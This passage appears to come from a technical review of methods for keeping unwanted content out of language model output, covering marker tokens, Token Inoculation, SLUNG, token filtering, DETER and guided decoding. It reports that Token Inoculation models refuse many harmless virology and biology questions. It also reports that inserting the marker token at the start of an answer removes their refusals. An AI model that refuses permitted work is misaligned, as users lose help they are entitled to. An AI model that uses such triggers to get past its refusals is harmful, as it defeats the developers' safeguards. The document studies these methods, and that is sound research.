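|---|---|---|---|
| Training on "director" (supported) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training on "Italian" (unsupported) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finished system, every word | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The generator trains on complete sentences, but it learns supported words without the hallucination branch and unsupported words without the content branch. The tendency to add unsupported details should therefore end up in the hallucination branch, whose influence the user can reduce after training.

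The table below compares this generator with three others: an ordinary one, one trained on sentences with the unsupported words deleted, and an elaborate earlier system whose output was closest to the reference sentences. The second column uses the researchers' own labeller, so it favours systems built around its labels. The last three columns come from human raters.

| Source of the sentence | Words labelled unsupported | Sentences rated factual | Sentences rated fluent or mostly fluent | Table entries covered |
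|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 23.8% | 32.0% | 98.7% | 4.47 |
| Ordinary generator | 4.2% | not rated | not rated | not rated |
| Unsupported words deleted | 0.7% | 86.1% | 93.5% | 4.07 |
| Earlier system | 10.1% | 55.0% | 97.4% | 4.45 |
| Three branches | 1.4% | 76.6% | 99.6% | 4.46 |

Deletion produced the most factual sentences by a clear margin. But its generator had learned from sentences with parts missing, so it wrote short ones that left things out. It produced only "wayne r. dynes is a professor" from a table that listed Wayne Dynes's birth date and three occupations. The three-branch generator included the birth date and more of the occupations, but it also called him American, which wasn't in the table.

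The branches needed the labels to work. An earlier generator with several branches but no labels to guide them had 8.0% of its words labelled unsupported, nearly twice the ordinary generator's rate. Better labels also helped. When Rebuffel and colleagues trained their generator on labels from an older method with a precision of only 21.3%, its BLEU score fell from 40.5 to 32.2.

The best setting gave the hallucination branch a small weight instead of turning it off completely. Precision and recall were measured with PARENT, which compares the word sequences in a sentence with both the table and the reference sentence. With the branch's weight at 0, precision was 80.4% and recall 45.0%. At 0.1, precision fell slightly to 79.0% and recall rose to 46.4%. At 0.3, both fell sharply, to 53.9% and 33.0%. A small weight probably helps partly because the labeller marks some supported words as unsupported,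 so the branch also contains some legitimate phrasing.

On ToTTo, a messier collection of tables and sentences, the three-branch generator did better than deletion on every human rating. Raters found 55.9% of its sentences fully factual, compared with 50.0% for deletion, and 91.2% at least mostly fluent, compared with 29.4%. The percentages fit a sample of 34 sentences. If that was the sample size, the generator produced only two more fully factual sentences than deletion did, but the difference in fluency is far too large to be explained by a small sample. A method by Filippova that gives each whole example one hallucination score reached only 32.4% fully factual, perhaps because the collection had too few clean examples for the generator to learn what a clean one looks like.

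### A marker for every sentence

Korbak and colleagues applied the same principle to general pretraining, with marker tokens in place of branches. They tested it on three kinds of unwanted content: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and they gave it a "good" or "bad" marker depending on which side of a threshold its score fell. The toxicity scorer was Detoxify, a neural classifier. The scorer for personal information used fixed patterns to find items such as email addresses and a trained model to recognise names. The code scorer was a program that counted style errors.

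The generator learns, without a special branch for bad text, that the words after a "bad" marker tend to differ from the words after a "good" one. When the generator produces text under the "good" marker, the developer stops it from writing either marker.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary training and four other ways of using the same scores. The first filters out whole documents. The second, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences instead of raising it. The other two adjust how strongly the generator learns from a piece of text according to its score. They judged every method on how much unwanted content the generator produced and how closely its predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model used as a measure of general ability.

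In samples written without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about thirteen times lower. No other method beat conditional training on both measures in any of the three tasks. The other methods included filtering, which prevents the model from learning anything else useful from the discarded documents. However, these generators had only a little over 100 million parameters, and discarding documents can hurt a small model trained on little data the most. Filtering might come closer to conditional training for a large model with plenty of clean text.

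### Source addresses as ready-made labels

Scoring every sentence takes computation, but web text already comes with a rough label, the address of its website. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put this address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They did not train the model to predict the addresses, and they left them out for the last 10%.

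That final stage, called a cooldown, deals with a general weakness of labelled training. A generator that has always seen a label does worse without one. A model of 1.6 billion parameters that was trained with web addresses throughout and tested without them averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. With the cooldown it averaged 56.7%, the same as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

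The addresses still worked as labels after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 pieces of text from each model and scored them with Detoxify, as Korbak and colleagues had. Starting the text with Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely than generating without an address. The address also reduced toxicity in the ordinary model, but by less.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the prompt contained only the address. A model that has just read Wikipedia's address will probably write an encyclopaedia article, which is rarely toxic. The test doesn't show whether the address would keep the model polite in an argument with a rude user. But it suggests that a label can change the character of the output even if no one designed it to mark toxicity.

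The address also affected accuracy. On a test of common sense, the model answered 60.9% of questions correctly when they followed the address of a trivia site, 54.7% when they followed no address, and 53.6% when they followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

A label doesn't need a recognisable meaning to help in training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the benchmark average stayed at 56.7%, so the benefit seems to come from showing which documents belong together. Topic labels written by a language model worked almost as well, at 56.6%, but producing them took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter generator. Labelling takes little compute only if the labeller is much smaller than the eight-billion-parameter model they used.

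### Tags that the generator learns to predict

In the systems so far, someone has to choose the label before the generator starts. A more ambitious design would have many tags, for content such as deceit, crime, sexual material and anger. A labeller would put the matching opening tag before each such passage and a closing tag after it, and the generator would learn to write the tags along with the text. The developer would rule out a kind of content by setting the probability of its opening tag to zero.

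Suppose the generator has written "The report is late," and gives the opening tag for insults a probability of 0.30, "please" 0.42 and "send" 0.28. Banning the tag rescales the other two to 0.60 and 0.40, so the generator continues with one of those words instead of starting an insult. With the same model, a publisher of crime fiction could permit the crime tag and a bank could ban it.

The ban depends on accurate tagging. If the labeller misses some insults in the training text, the generator learns that insults can also appear without a tag, and the ban doesn't prevent those. The labeller must also distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. If it tags "He called me an idiot" as an insult, the ban will stop the model from writing that sentence for someone who is reporting abuse. Similarly, a model banned from generating anything tagged as deceit should still be able to warn a user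 about a fraud.

Adding or redefining a tag would mean relabelling the whole pretraining collection and repeating the most expensive stage of training. If the weights leaked, criminals could use a tag for criminal behaviour to turn that behaviour on, so publishing the weights of such a model would be unwise. The method also depends on the labeller recognising the behaviour, which becomes less reliable if the generator is much more capable than the people and models doing the labelling.

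Maini and colleagues tested a simpler version with a single tag for potentially unsafe content. Two labellers scored the training text from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score because they cared more about finding unsafe text than about avoiding false positives. They then inserted the tag at random positions in unsafe passages only, with the number of tags equal to 5% of the passage's length. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest rate of harmful answers.

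The tag therefore recurs throughout an unsafe passage rather than marking where it begins or ends. A generator that learned this pattern perfectly would give the tag about a 5% chance of coming next in unsafe text and no chance in safe text. The generator has in effect learned to label its own writing, and the developer can read the label from that probability.

Safe Beam Search uses this probability to steer the output. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished versions of a text, called beams, extends each one by a token, and retains the most probable results. The safe version adds a check between those steps:

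1. For each beam, take the most probable next tokens and add each of them to the beam, which gives a pool of candidates.
2. For each candidate, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the pool with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, keep the candidates with the highest overall probability as the new beams.

The example below has two beams, "The report is late, you" and "The report is late, so", with three possible next words each.

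| Candidate ending | Probability of the text | Probability of the tag next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you idiot" | 0.30 | 4.5% | discarded |
| "you should" | 0.20 | 0.3% | kept |
| "you clown" | 0.05 | 4.0% | discarded |
| "so send" | 0.15 | 0.2% | kept |
| "so please" | 0.10 | 0.1% | safe, but less probable |
| "so hurry" | 0.04 | 0.4% | discarded |

The search drops the most probable candidate because it is likely to lead to the tag. It also drops the harmless "so hurry", because it has to discard half of the pool at every step, even if those candidates are safe. For the same reason, half of the candidates survive even when all of them are harmful. The rule compares candidates with each other and has no threshold for what is acceptable, so it can't make the model stop or refuse. It also needs more computation than ordinary beam search, because the model has to process every candidate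 to find its tag probability, rather than only the ones it keeps.

Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and, before any fine-tuning, gave them the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The ordinary model produced harmful completions 44% of the time and the safety-trained model 11%. This difference can't all be attributed to the tag, because the safety-trained model had also learned from harmful web pages rewritten as educational material, examples of refusals and moral lessons. A test after an extra round of training on mathematics gives a better indication of the tag's contribution. The rate of harmful answers was 20.0% with the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons but no tag, and about 8% with the tag added.

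### Marking hazardous science and refusing without the mark

A model can easily do without toxic language, but hazardous science overlaps with useful science. A model that refuses every question about viruses can't help a medical student learn about them. Lee and colleagues proposed a method called Token Inoculation in *Mark, Don't Erase*. It trains the generator to give the hazardous answer when a marker token is present and to refuse the same question when the token is absent. The provider then runs the model without the token.

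To find hazardous sentences, they started with two lists of keywords. One has terms for manipulating organisms, such as "plasmid" and "gain-of-function", and the other has clinical terms, such as "patient" and "mortality". They took 1,000 sentences matching each list and used a small neural network to turn every sentence into an embedding. The line from the average clinical embedding to the average manipulation embedding gives a direction h, and the hazard score of a sentence with embedding e is the cosine of the angle between the two:

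score(e) = (e · h) / (|e| |h|)

In a simplified two-dimensional case with h = (0, 1), a sentence at (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.32 and one at (1.0, 0.1) scores 0.10. With the threshold at 0.15, only the first gets the mark. The score depends on how closely a sentence's wording resembles the keyword lists, so it is a rough guide to danger.

Training has two stages and starts with a model that can already follow instructions. In the first, the marking stage, the model continues pretraining on 10,000 general documents from Wikipedia and 5,000 biology documents in which the token precedes each hazardous sentence. This teaches the model what the token means. The second stage is fine-tuning on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, with the token placed directly before the correct answer. For 500 of those questions, the model also sees a version without the token, followed by a refusal.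 About 7,000 ordinary questions and conversations help it keep its other abilities. In both stages, Lee and colleagues masked the loss on the token, so the model never learns to write it.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The benign questions come from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and cover biology, virology and non-science subjects. Plain refusal training used the same refusals and ordinary material but left out the token and the hazardous answers. RMU and NPO are unlearning methods, which edit the model's weights to remove the hazardous knowledge. The last column combines safety and usefulness in one score.

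| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Benign questions answered correctly | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | – |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 0.83 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 0.42 |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.69 |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% | 0.51 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of the original hazardous accuracy that was lost and the share of the original virology accuracy that remains. For Token Inoculation, the first share is 1 − 17.9/79.2, or 0.77. Virology accuracy fell from 53.6% to 48.2%, so the second share is 0.90 and the combined score is 0.83.

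This score favours methods that refuse. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. RMU's 22.9% is no better than guessing, so it isn't evidence that RMU left more hazardous knowledge in place than Token Inoculation did. An ideal unlearning method that reduced the model to guessing on hazardous questions and harmed nothing else would score only 0.81, slightly below Token Inoculation. The score for plain refusal training is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.35 over three runs.

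Open-ended questions are a better test because the model has to write the answer itself. Three other language models checked each response for practical details that could help someone produce a biological hazard, and a response counted as actionable if at least one of them found any.

| Method | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: actionable | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
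|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Plain refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

The unlearned models rarely refuse. They mostly give wrong answers, which can still contain a usable quantity or procedure. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were the most dangerous, 38.7% of RMU's responses were actionable, compared with 8.5% for Token Inoculation. Plain refusal training was even safer, at 2.8%, so Token Inoculation's advantage over it is that it answers more of the harmless questions. Each method had only one run in this format.

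Even so, a model trained with Token Inoculation refuses many harmless questions. In the multiple-choice test it refused 33 of the 166 virology questions, or 20%, while a model given plain refusal training refused 97. It refused 30% in the open-ended test and 25% in the chat format that a real service would use. In that chat format it also refused 20% of general biology questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 89.6% to 66.4%. The multiple-choice benign average hides much of this kind of loss because it includes non-science questions, which the model almost never refuses.

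Both stages of training contributed. Without the marks in continued pretraining, the fine-tuned model answered 36.9% of hazardous questions correctly, about twice the rate under the full method. Lee and colleagues also report that the model refused more selectively when it kept more of its hazardous knowledge.

Token Inoculation had the best combined score on all five models tested, but its hazardous accuracy ranged from 17.4% on the smallest Qwen model to 30.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, which also lost about 16 percentage points on the benign questions. The method also worked for cybersecurity, but the researchers had to add harmless security material to the training data because the model otherwise tended to refuse too much.

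A user who learns about the token might type it into a question. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B then refuses in the chat format. If the service's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, doesn't include the special token, it splits the typed string into five ordinary tokens.

| Where the token appears | Hazardous refused | Virology refused | Biology refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 86.3% | 25.3% | 20.4% |
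| In the question, as one token | 88.8% | 38.0% | 32.1% |
| In the question, as five pieces | 97.3% | 77.7% | 50.4% |
| At the start of the model's answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Typing the token inside the question makes the model refuse more often, and refusals rise most on harmless questions. When it was typed as a single token, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of even the non-science questions. The token's position explains this change, since in fine-tuning it always came directly before the answer and never inside the question.

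When the provider puts the token at the start of the answer, Qwen2.5-14B refuses nothing and answers 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, slightly more than the original model. A service that lets customers write the first words of a reply would therefore have to remove the token from their text. Lee and colleagues do not claim to protect against someone who has the weights, because that person could insert the token directly.

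## The case for giving the generator no lesson from labelled content

Anyone who can supply the right label can get a generator to write what it learned under that label, as happened when Lee and colleagues put the marker token at the start of their model's answers. Wang and colleagues raise this as a general objection to marker tokens and to steering from outside. With both methods, the generator first learns to produce the harmful content and the developer then tries to suppress it. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards) may still elicit the content, and anyone with the weights can tamper with the controls. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once pretraining has created it.

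Wang and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, make sure that training never rewards the generator for predicting labelled content. Wang and colleagues still let the generator read the labelled words so that it learns what they mean, while Rathi and Radford got their strongest results by hiding them.

### Three losses for the same token

Wang and colleagues call their method SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A labeller marks each token as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss, and high-risk tokens get a replacement, f:

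L = − Σ [ mᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) + (1 − mᵢ) · f(xᵢ) ]

As before, mᵢ is 0 for a labelled token and 1 for any other. In the masked version of SLUNG, f is 0, which gives ordinary loss masking. In the unlikelihood version, f is log(1 − p), where p is the probability the generator gave to the labelled token. The loss grows as p grows.

Suppose the generator has read "The report is late, you" and gives "idiot" a probability of 0.2. It computes this probability from the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. The gradient of the loss determines whether training raises or lowers each score, and how strongly.

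| Loss on "idiot" | Formula | Value | Push on the score of "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log p | 1.61 | up, with strength 1 − p = 0.8 |
| Masked | 0 | 0 | none |
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | 0.22 | down, with strength p = 0.2 |

The unlikelihood push is strongest when the generator gives the insult a high probability. Its strength is 0.9 at a probability of 0.9 and almost zero at 0.001, so training barely lowers the word's probability further once the generator has stopped predicting it.

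A masked insult still affects training indirectly, because the loss on later words adjusts how the generator represents the insult. Wang and colleagues rely on this effect to teach the generator to understand such text.

### Toxic posts that the generator reads but does not imitate

They tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining near the end, with about four billion tokens to go, and replaced roughly 5% of the remaining text with Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's original data. OLMo had therefore seen little toxic text before the experiment, which made it easier to attribute any change to the new posts.

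The posts contained about 212 million tokens. A small classifier scored each sentence's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers sorted them into three groups: not toxic (below 0.0001), possibly toxic, and definitely toxic (above 0.99). They compared five versions of the model. The last column gives perplexity on harmless Reddit text that the models had not seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

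| Version | Not toxic (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | absent | absent | absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | ordinary loss | absent | absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | ordinary loss | masked | masked | 17.14 |
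| Unlikelihood SLUNG | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

The low-risk baseline shows how Reddit's style affects the model when the toxic sentences are left out. Each version then continued 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test of toxic output, and an outside service scored the continuations. The toxic baseline produced significantly more toxic text than any other version, and the original OLMo produced the least. Both SLUNG versions fell in between, and they still produced less toxic text than the toxic baseline after fine-tuning on 150,000 instructions.

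Masking did not completely cancel the effect of the posts. In a shorter experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More masked text made the output somewhat more toxic, but the increase was much smaller than with the ordinary loss. The labeller may have missed some insults, or the generator may have picked up the tone of its input. The experiment had one run per setting and couldn't separate these explanations.

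When the labeller wrongly marks a harmless word, masking only means the generator misses a chance to learn it, but the unlikelihood loss teaches the generator to avoid it. Wang and colleagues found that applying this loss to the possibly toxic sentences slightly damaged the model, so they limited it to the definitely toxic ones. Even then, the resulting model predicted harmless Reddit text worse than every other version trained on Reddit. On OLMo's usual training text, all the retrained versions had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83.

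### Facts about people the generator does not name

Copyrighted text poses a similar problem, since a developer may want a model to know about a book without reproducing it. Wang and colleagues used TOFU as a small stand-in for such text. TOFU is a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, whom no model could have learned about earlier. They fine-tuned OLMo on the answers alone and labelled the authors' names as high-risk. GPT-4o judged whether the model's answers were correct.

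| Training | Answers containing an invented author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often used names because it copied them from the questions. The SLUNG models avoided them. Asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, the masked model replied that "she" is best known for writing chick lit books.

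Masking alone nearly eliminated the names, which is surprising because nothing in the loss penalised them. A likely explanation is that many answers contain "she" or "he" where a name could also appear. Training raises the probability of these pronouns but never of the names, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, the names become less probable.

Suppressing the names removed some knowledge, lowering the share of fully correct answers by six to seven percentage points compared with ordinary training. The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgements by hand on only 15 answers, so small differences between the two SLUNG versions mean little.

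### Keeping a whole subject out of training

Rathi and Radford tried to produce a generator that lacks knowledge of an entire subject. They chose medicine as the forget domain, and biology was the closest part of the retain domain. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

They filter tokens because a generator can learn from very short passages. They give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up some basic French from occasional French sentences in its English training documents. In their own data, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so a filter that discards whole documents either leaves many medical passages in place or throws away a lot of other text.

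Labelling every token by hand would be impossible, so they built the labeller in stages:

1. They ran sample documents through Gemma 2 9B, an existing language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into thousands of separate features. Other language models described each feature in words and picked out the medical ones, of which about 600 passed a quality check.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, so that all of "insert the catheter" counts as medical and not just "catheter".
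3. They trained a much smaller labeller on these examples.
4. The small labeller went through the whole pretraining collection and marked the medical tokens.

Rathi and Radford then tried both loss masking and token removal on the marked tokens. Given "She took penicillin for the infection and flew home", with "penicillin" and "infection" marked, a generator trained with masking might still learn that penicillin is related to infections. Removal prevents this, but the generator then has to learn ordinary English from a sentence missing two words.

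### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation an ordinary generator would need to become equally good, or equally bad, at predicting medical text. If a filtered generator used an amount C_filtered to reach some medical loss, and an ordinary generator would reach the same loss with C_ordinary, then

compute slowdown = C_filtered / C_ordinary

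They estimated C_ordinary from ordinary generators of different sizes. The losses of these generators lie close to a straight line when plotted against computation with both axes logarithmic. Suppose ordinary generators reach a medical loss of 4.0 with 1 unit of computation and 3.0 with 100 units. The line between these points gives a loss of about 3.46 at 10 units. A filtered generator that needed 1,000 units to reach 3.46 has a slowdown of 1,000/10, or 100.

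For generators with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, and document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with generator size. In tests of loss masking on smaller generators, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

The figure of 7,000 is less exact than it looks, because it probably depends on extending the line beyond the measured points. Rathi and Radford scaled training text in proportion to model size, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. An ordinary generator with a 7,000th of the computation would therefore have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest generator they report training had 61 million. An effect in the thousands is still plausible, and in any case the effect is far larger than that of document filtering.

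A generator with a high loss on medical text may still be useful for medicine, especially if training ignored the loss on medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore fine-tuned their largest generators to answer questions. The filtered generators scored close to random guessing on two collections of medical exam questions.

The researchers also asked common health questions in free form, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. The paper's text says token filtering made the answers four times less coherent and relevant and ten times less correct, but a chart caption gives three times and up to twenty times, so only the rough size of the effect is certain. Document filtering had a milder effect. Asked how adults get botulism, the ordinary generator correctly named contaminated food. The one trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the one trained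 with token removal described a disorder of dividing cells.

### The cost to neighbouring subjects

The filtered generators scored about as well as the ordinary one on exam questions outside medicine and biology. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology. Their answers to general requests were very slightly worse, although that comparison comes from a single run.

*DETER*, a paper from a separate group (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), reports larger side effects from token removal. Glarou and Jaggi tested generators with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, again with medicine as the forget domain. They measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which reveals small changes better than counting right answers does. The table shows how much each method raised the largest generator's loss compared with no filtering. Ideally, the increase is large for medicine and small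 elsewhere.

| Method | General web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Token removal harmed performance on medicine more than twice as much as document filtering did, but it also did more than twice the harm to biology. With both methods, the harm to biology was about a third of the harm to medicine. Rathi and Radford had found that token filtering does less harm to biology than document filtering for the same harm to medicine. They tried many thresholds, while Glarou and Jaggi compared only one setting of each method at this size. The later result therefore doesn't overturn the earlier one, but it suggests that the advantage of token filtering depends on the labeller, the threshold and the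 measure.

### Training against the labelled text

Glarou and Jaggi argue that filtering gives the generator no explicit signal about how to behave on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. A generator trained on filtered data can still learn some medicine from whatever the labeller missed. Their method, DETER, discards the most medical documents, which hold 20% of all tokens, and uses the most medical of these as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the generator takes one step of gradient ascent on the negative examples, which changes its weights to raise its loss on them instead of lowering it.

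Gradient ascent resembles the unlikelihood loss but is harsher. For a token with a probability of 0.2, it pushes the score down with a strength of 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the push gets stronger as the probability falls. It tends to damage general abilities when applied to a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it does less harm during pretraining because the ordinary training steps in between keep rebuilding useful predictions. They compared it with six other objectives, most of them more restrained, and it gave the best balance between preserving general ability and making medicine hard to relearn.

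In the table, DETER raised the loss on medical questions the most while raising the loss on biology questions by only a seventh as much. Training procedures normally keep a running average of past gradients, and this result depended on DETER keeping separate averages for the ordinary and the reversed steps. In one test on the smallest generator, using one average for both made the loss on biology text rise by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

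Labelling mistakes also do more harm when the generator trains against labelled content. A harmless document that the labeller wrongly marks is left out of the ordinary training text, and if it scores high enough, the generator also trains against it.

### Labels from a language model's own predictions

People can describe broad categories such as toxicity and medicine in advance, but it is harder to describe every password or account number that might turn up in a company's data. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a public language model as the labeller. That model was not trained on the private data, so it should predict private strings poorly.

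Their program computes the public model's average loss over short windows of text, typically four tokens long, and selects every window at or above a threshold. If the model gives each token in a line of ordinary code a probability of 0.5, the average loss is 0.69. If it gives each token in a random password a probability of 0.002, the average loss is 6.2. A threshold of 4 would therefore select only the password. In the password experiments, the program masks a token only if all four windows containing it are selected, and it also masks exact copies elsewhere.

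Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 20 billion parameters on 11,250 coding conversations, most of which contained one of a hundred invented private values. An attacker then supplied roughly the first three quarters of each value and made 128 attempts to complete it. Without masking, the attacker recovered 66.3% of the values, at least approximately. Masking with the strictest threshold reduced this to 2.3%, and the model did just as well on the coding tasks. Masking the same number of tokens at random left the recovery rate at 66% or higher, so the reduction depended on which tokens were masked.

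The method treats anything unfamiliar as private, which works better for code than for ordinary prose. On a broad collection of personal information, its best F1 was 0.29, compared with 0.79 for a labeller trained on that kind of data. The coding tests all used one software library, so it is unclear how much useful but unusual material the method would mask elsewhere.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two reference models to protect a model that already refuses harmful requests. Customers often fine-tune such models on their own data, which can weaken the refusals even when the data look harmless. The researchers found the biggest changes in the first few tokens of a reply, which changed from a refusal such as "I cannot" to an agreement to help. Masking the first five tokens of every reply made the model safer but less useful, and later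 tokens still caused some of the damage.

Their method, TOSS, trains one reference model on harmful conversations and another on useful ones. Each token in the customer's data gets the score

s = log p_harmful − log p_useful

where the two probabilities come from the two reference models. Suppose "Sure", at the start of a reply to a dangerous request, has a probability of 0.6 under the harmful model and 0.2 under the useful one. Its score is 1.10. If "flour" in a recipe has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, its score is −1.61. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and masks the loss on the top 10%. A second version, TOSS-Pro, adds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful model's training data, retrains that model and scores the tokens again.

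The test dataset combined 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each resulting model's replies with those of a model fine-tuned on the full dataset, so 50% means no improvement. SEAL is an earlier method that discards whole examples. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Preferred on safety (Anthropic's test) | Preferred on safety (HEx-PHI) | Preferred on usefulness |
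|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens discarded | 52.5% | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| SEAL | 58.2% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| TOSS | 88.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9% | 93.8% | 68.9% |

TOSS was clearly better than SEAL on all three tests, but the comparison put SEAL at a disadvantage. The researchers report discarding 10% of the data with every method. For SEAL, that would be about 11,000 examples, so at least half of the harmful ones would have stayed in. TOSS could discard the 10% of tokens that did the most damage.

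The percentages also measure improvement over a model trained on thousands of harmful replies, and they don't show how often the protected model still gave harmful replies. On HEx-PHI, even discarding random tokens appeared to help. Llama's pretraining was already complete, so TOSS could only keep the fine-tuning from teaching the model to comply, and any harmful knowledge it already had remained.

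### What the generator loses by not learning

The main objection to withholding content is that it limits what a model understands. A chatbot that has never learned from insults may not notice when a user is being abusive, and one that knows nothing about poisons may not recognise a request for poison. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that developers should train a model to predict the answers it must refuse. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is difficult for knowledge with both good and bad uses. They suggest that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and give trusted users an unfiltered one.

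SLUNG's answer is to let the generator read labelled content without learning to write it. If a training text contains "you idiot" followed by "please don't speak to me like that", recognising the insult helps the generator lower its loss on the reply. Wang and colleagues report that both versions of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than the model trained on the same posts in the ordinary way. Rathi and Radford dispute that refusing requires much understanding, because after token removal their generators still learned to refuse medical questions well.

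Masking the loss on a passage leaves the text readable, however, and Tyagi and colleagues warn that the generator may still learn from it through context or repetition. If a masked recipe for an explosive precedes an unmasked account of why the mixture blew up, the generator has to use the recipe to predict the account. Token removal prevents this, but it also removes the context from which SLUNG's generator learns to understand such content.

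## The case for keeping the labeller outside an unchanged generator

Masking and token removal limit what a generator learns, and a developer who later wants it to have the missing knowledge must retrain it. Supporters of outside steering would train the generator on everything and then leave its weights unchanged. In their designs, a labeller reads the text as the generator produces it, and either changes the odds of the next token or stops the reply.

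The advantages of an external labeller are mostly practical. A developer can attach one to an existing generator and, when the definition of "unwanted" changes, update it without retraining the generator. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report in *HaloGuard 2.0* that the two training runs for their English labeller took less than six hours in total on two graphics processors. The drawback, which Wang and colleagues raise, is that the generator retains its knowledge of the unwanted content.

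### Guided decoding

The FUDGE formula multiplies the generator's probability for a token by the labeller's estimate that the text will be clean. Guided decoding in its general form raises that estimate to a power w:

p(token | text so far, clean) ∝ p(token | text so far) · p(clean | text so far, token)^w

Suppose the generator has written "The report is late, you" and gives the next word a 0.6 probability of being "idiot" and 0.4 of being "should". The labeller gives the text a 0.1 chance of being clean if the next word is "idiot" and 0.9 if it is "should".

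| w | Product for "idiot" | Product for "should" | Probabilities after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% and 40% |
| 1 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 14% and 86% |
| 2 | 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.324 | 2% and 98% |

With w at 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and it gives the right answer if both networks' probabilities are accurate. But a 14% chance of an insult is still high, especially since a long reply has many places where one could appear. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a w above 1 to favour the wanted label more strongly.

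A higher power w also magnifies the labeller's mistakes. If the labeller wrongly gives one harmless word a score of 0.5 and gives an equally harmless second word 0.9, the odds of generating the second word over the first are multiplied by 1.8 at w = 1 and by about 19 at w = 5.

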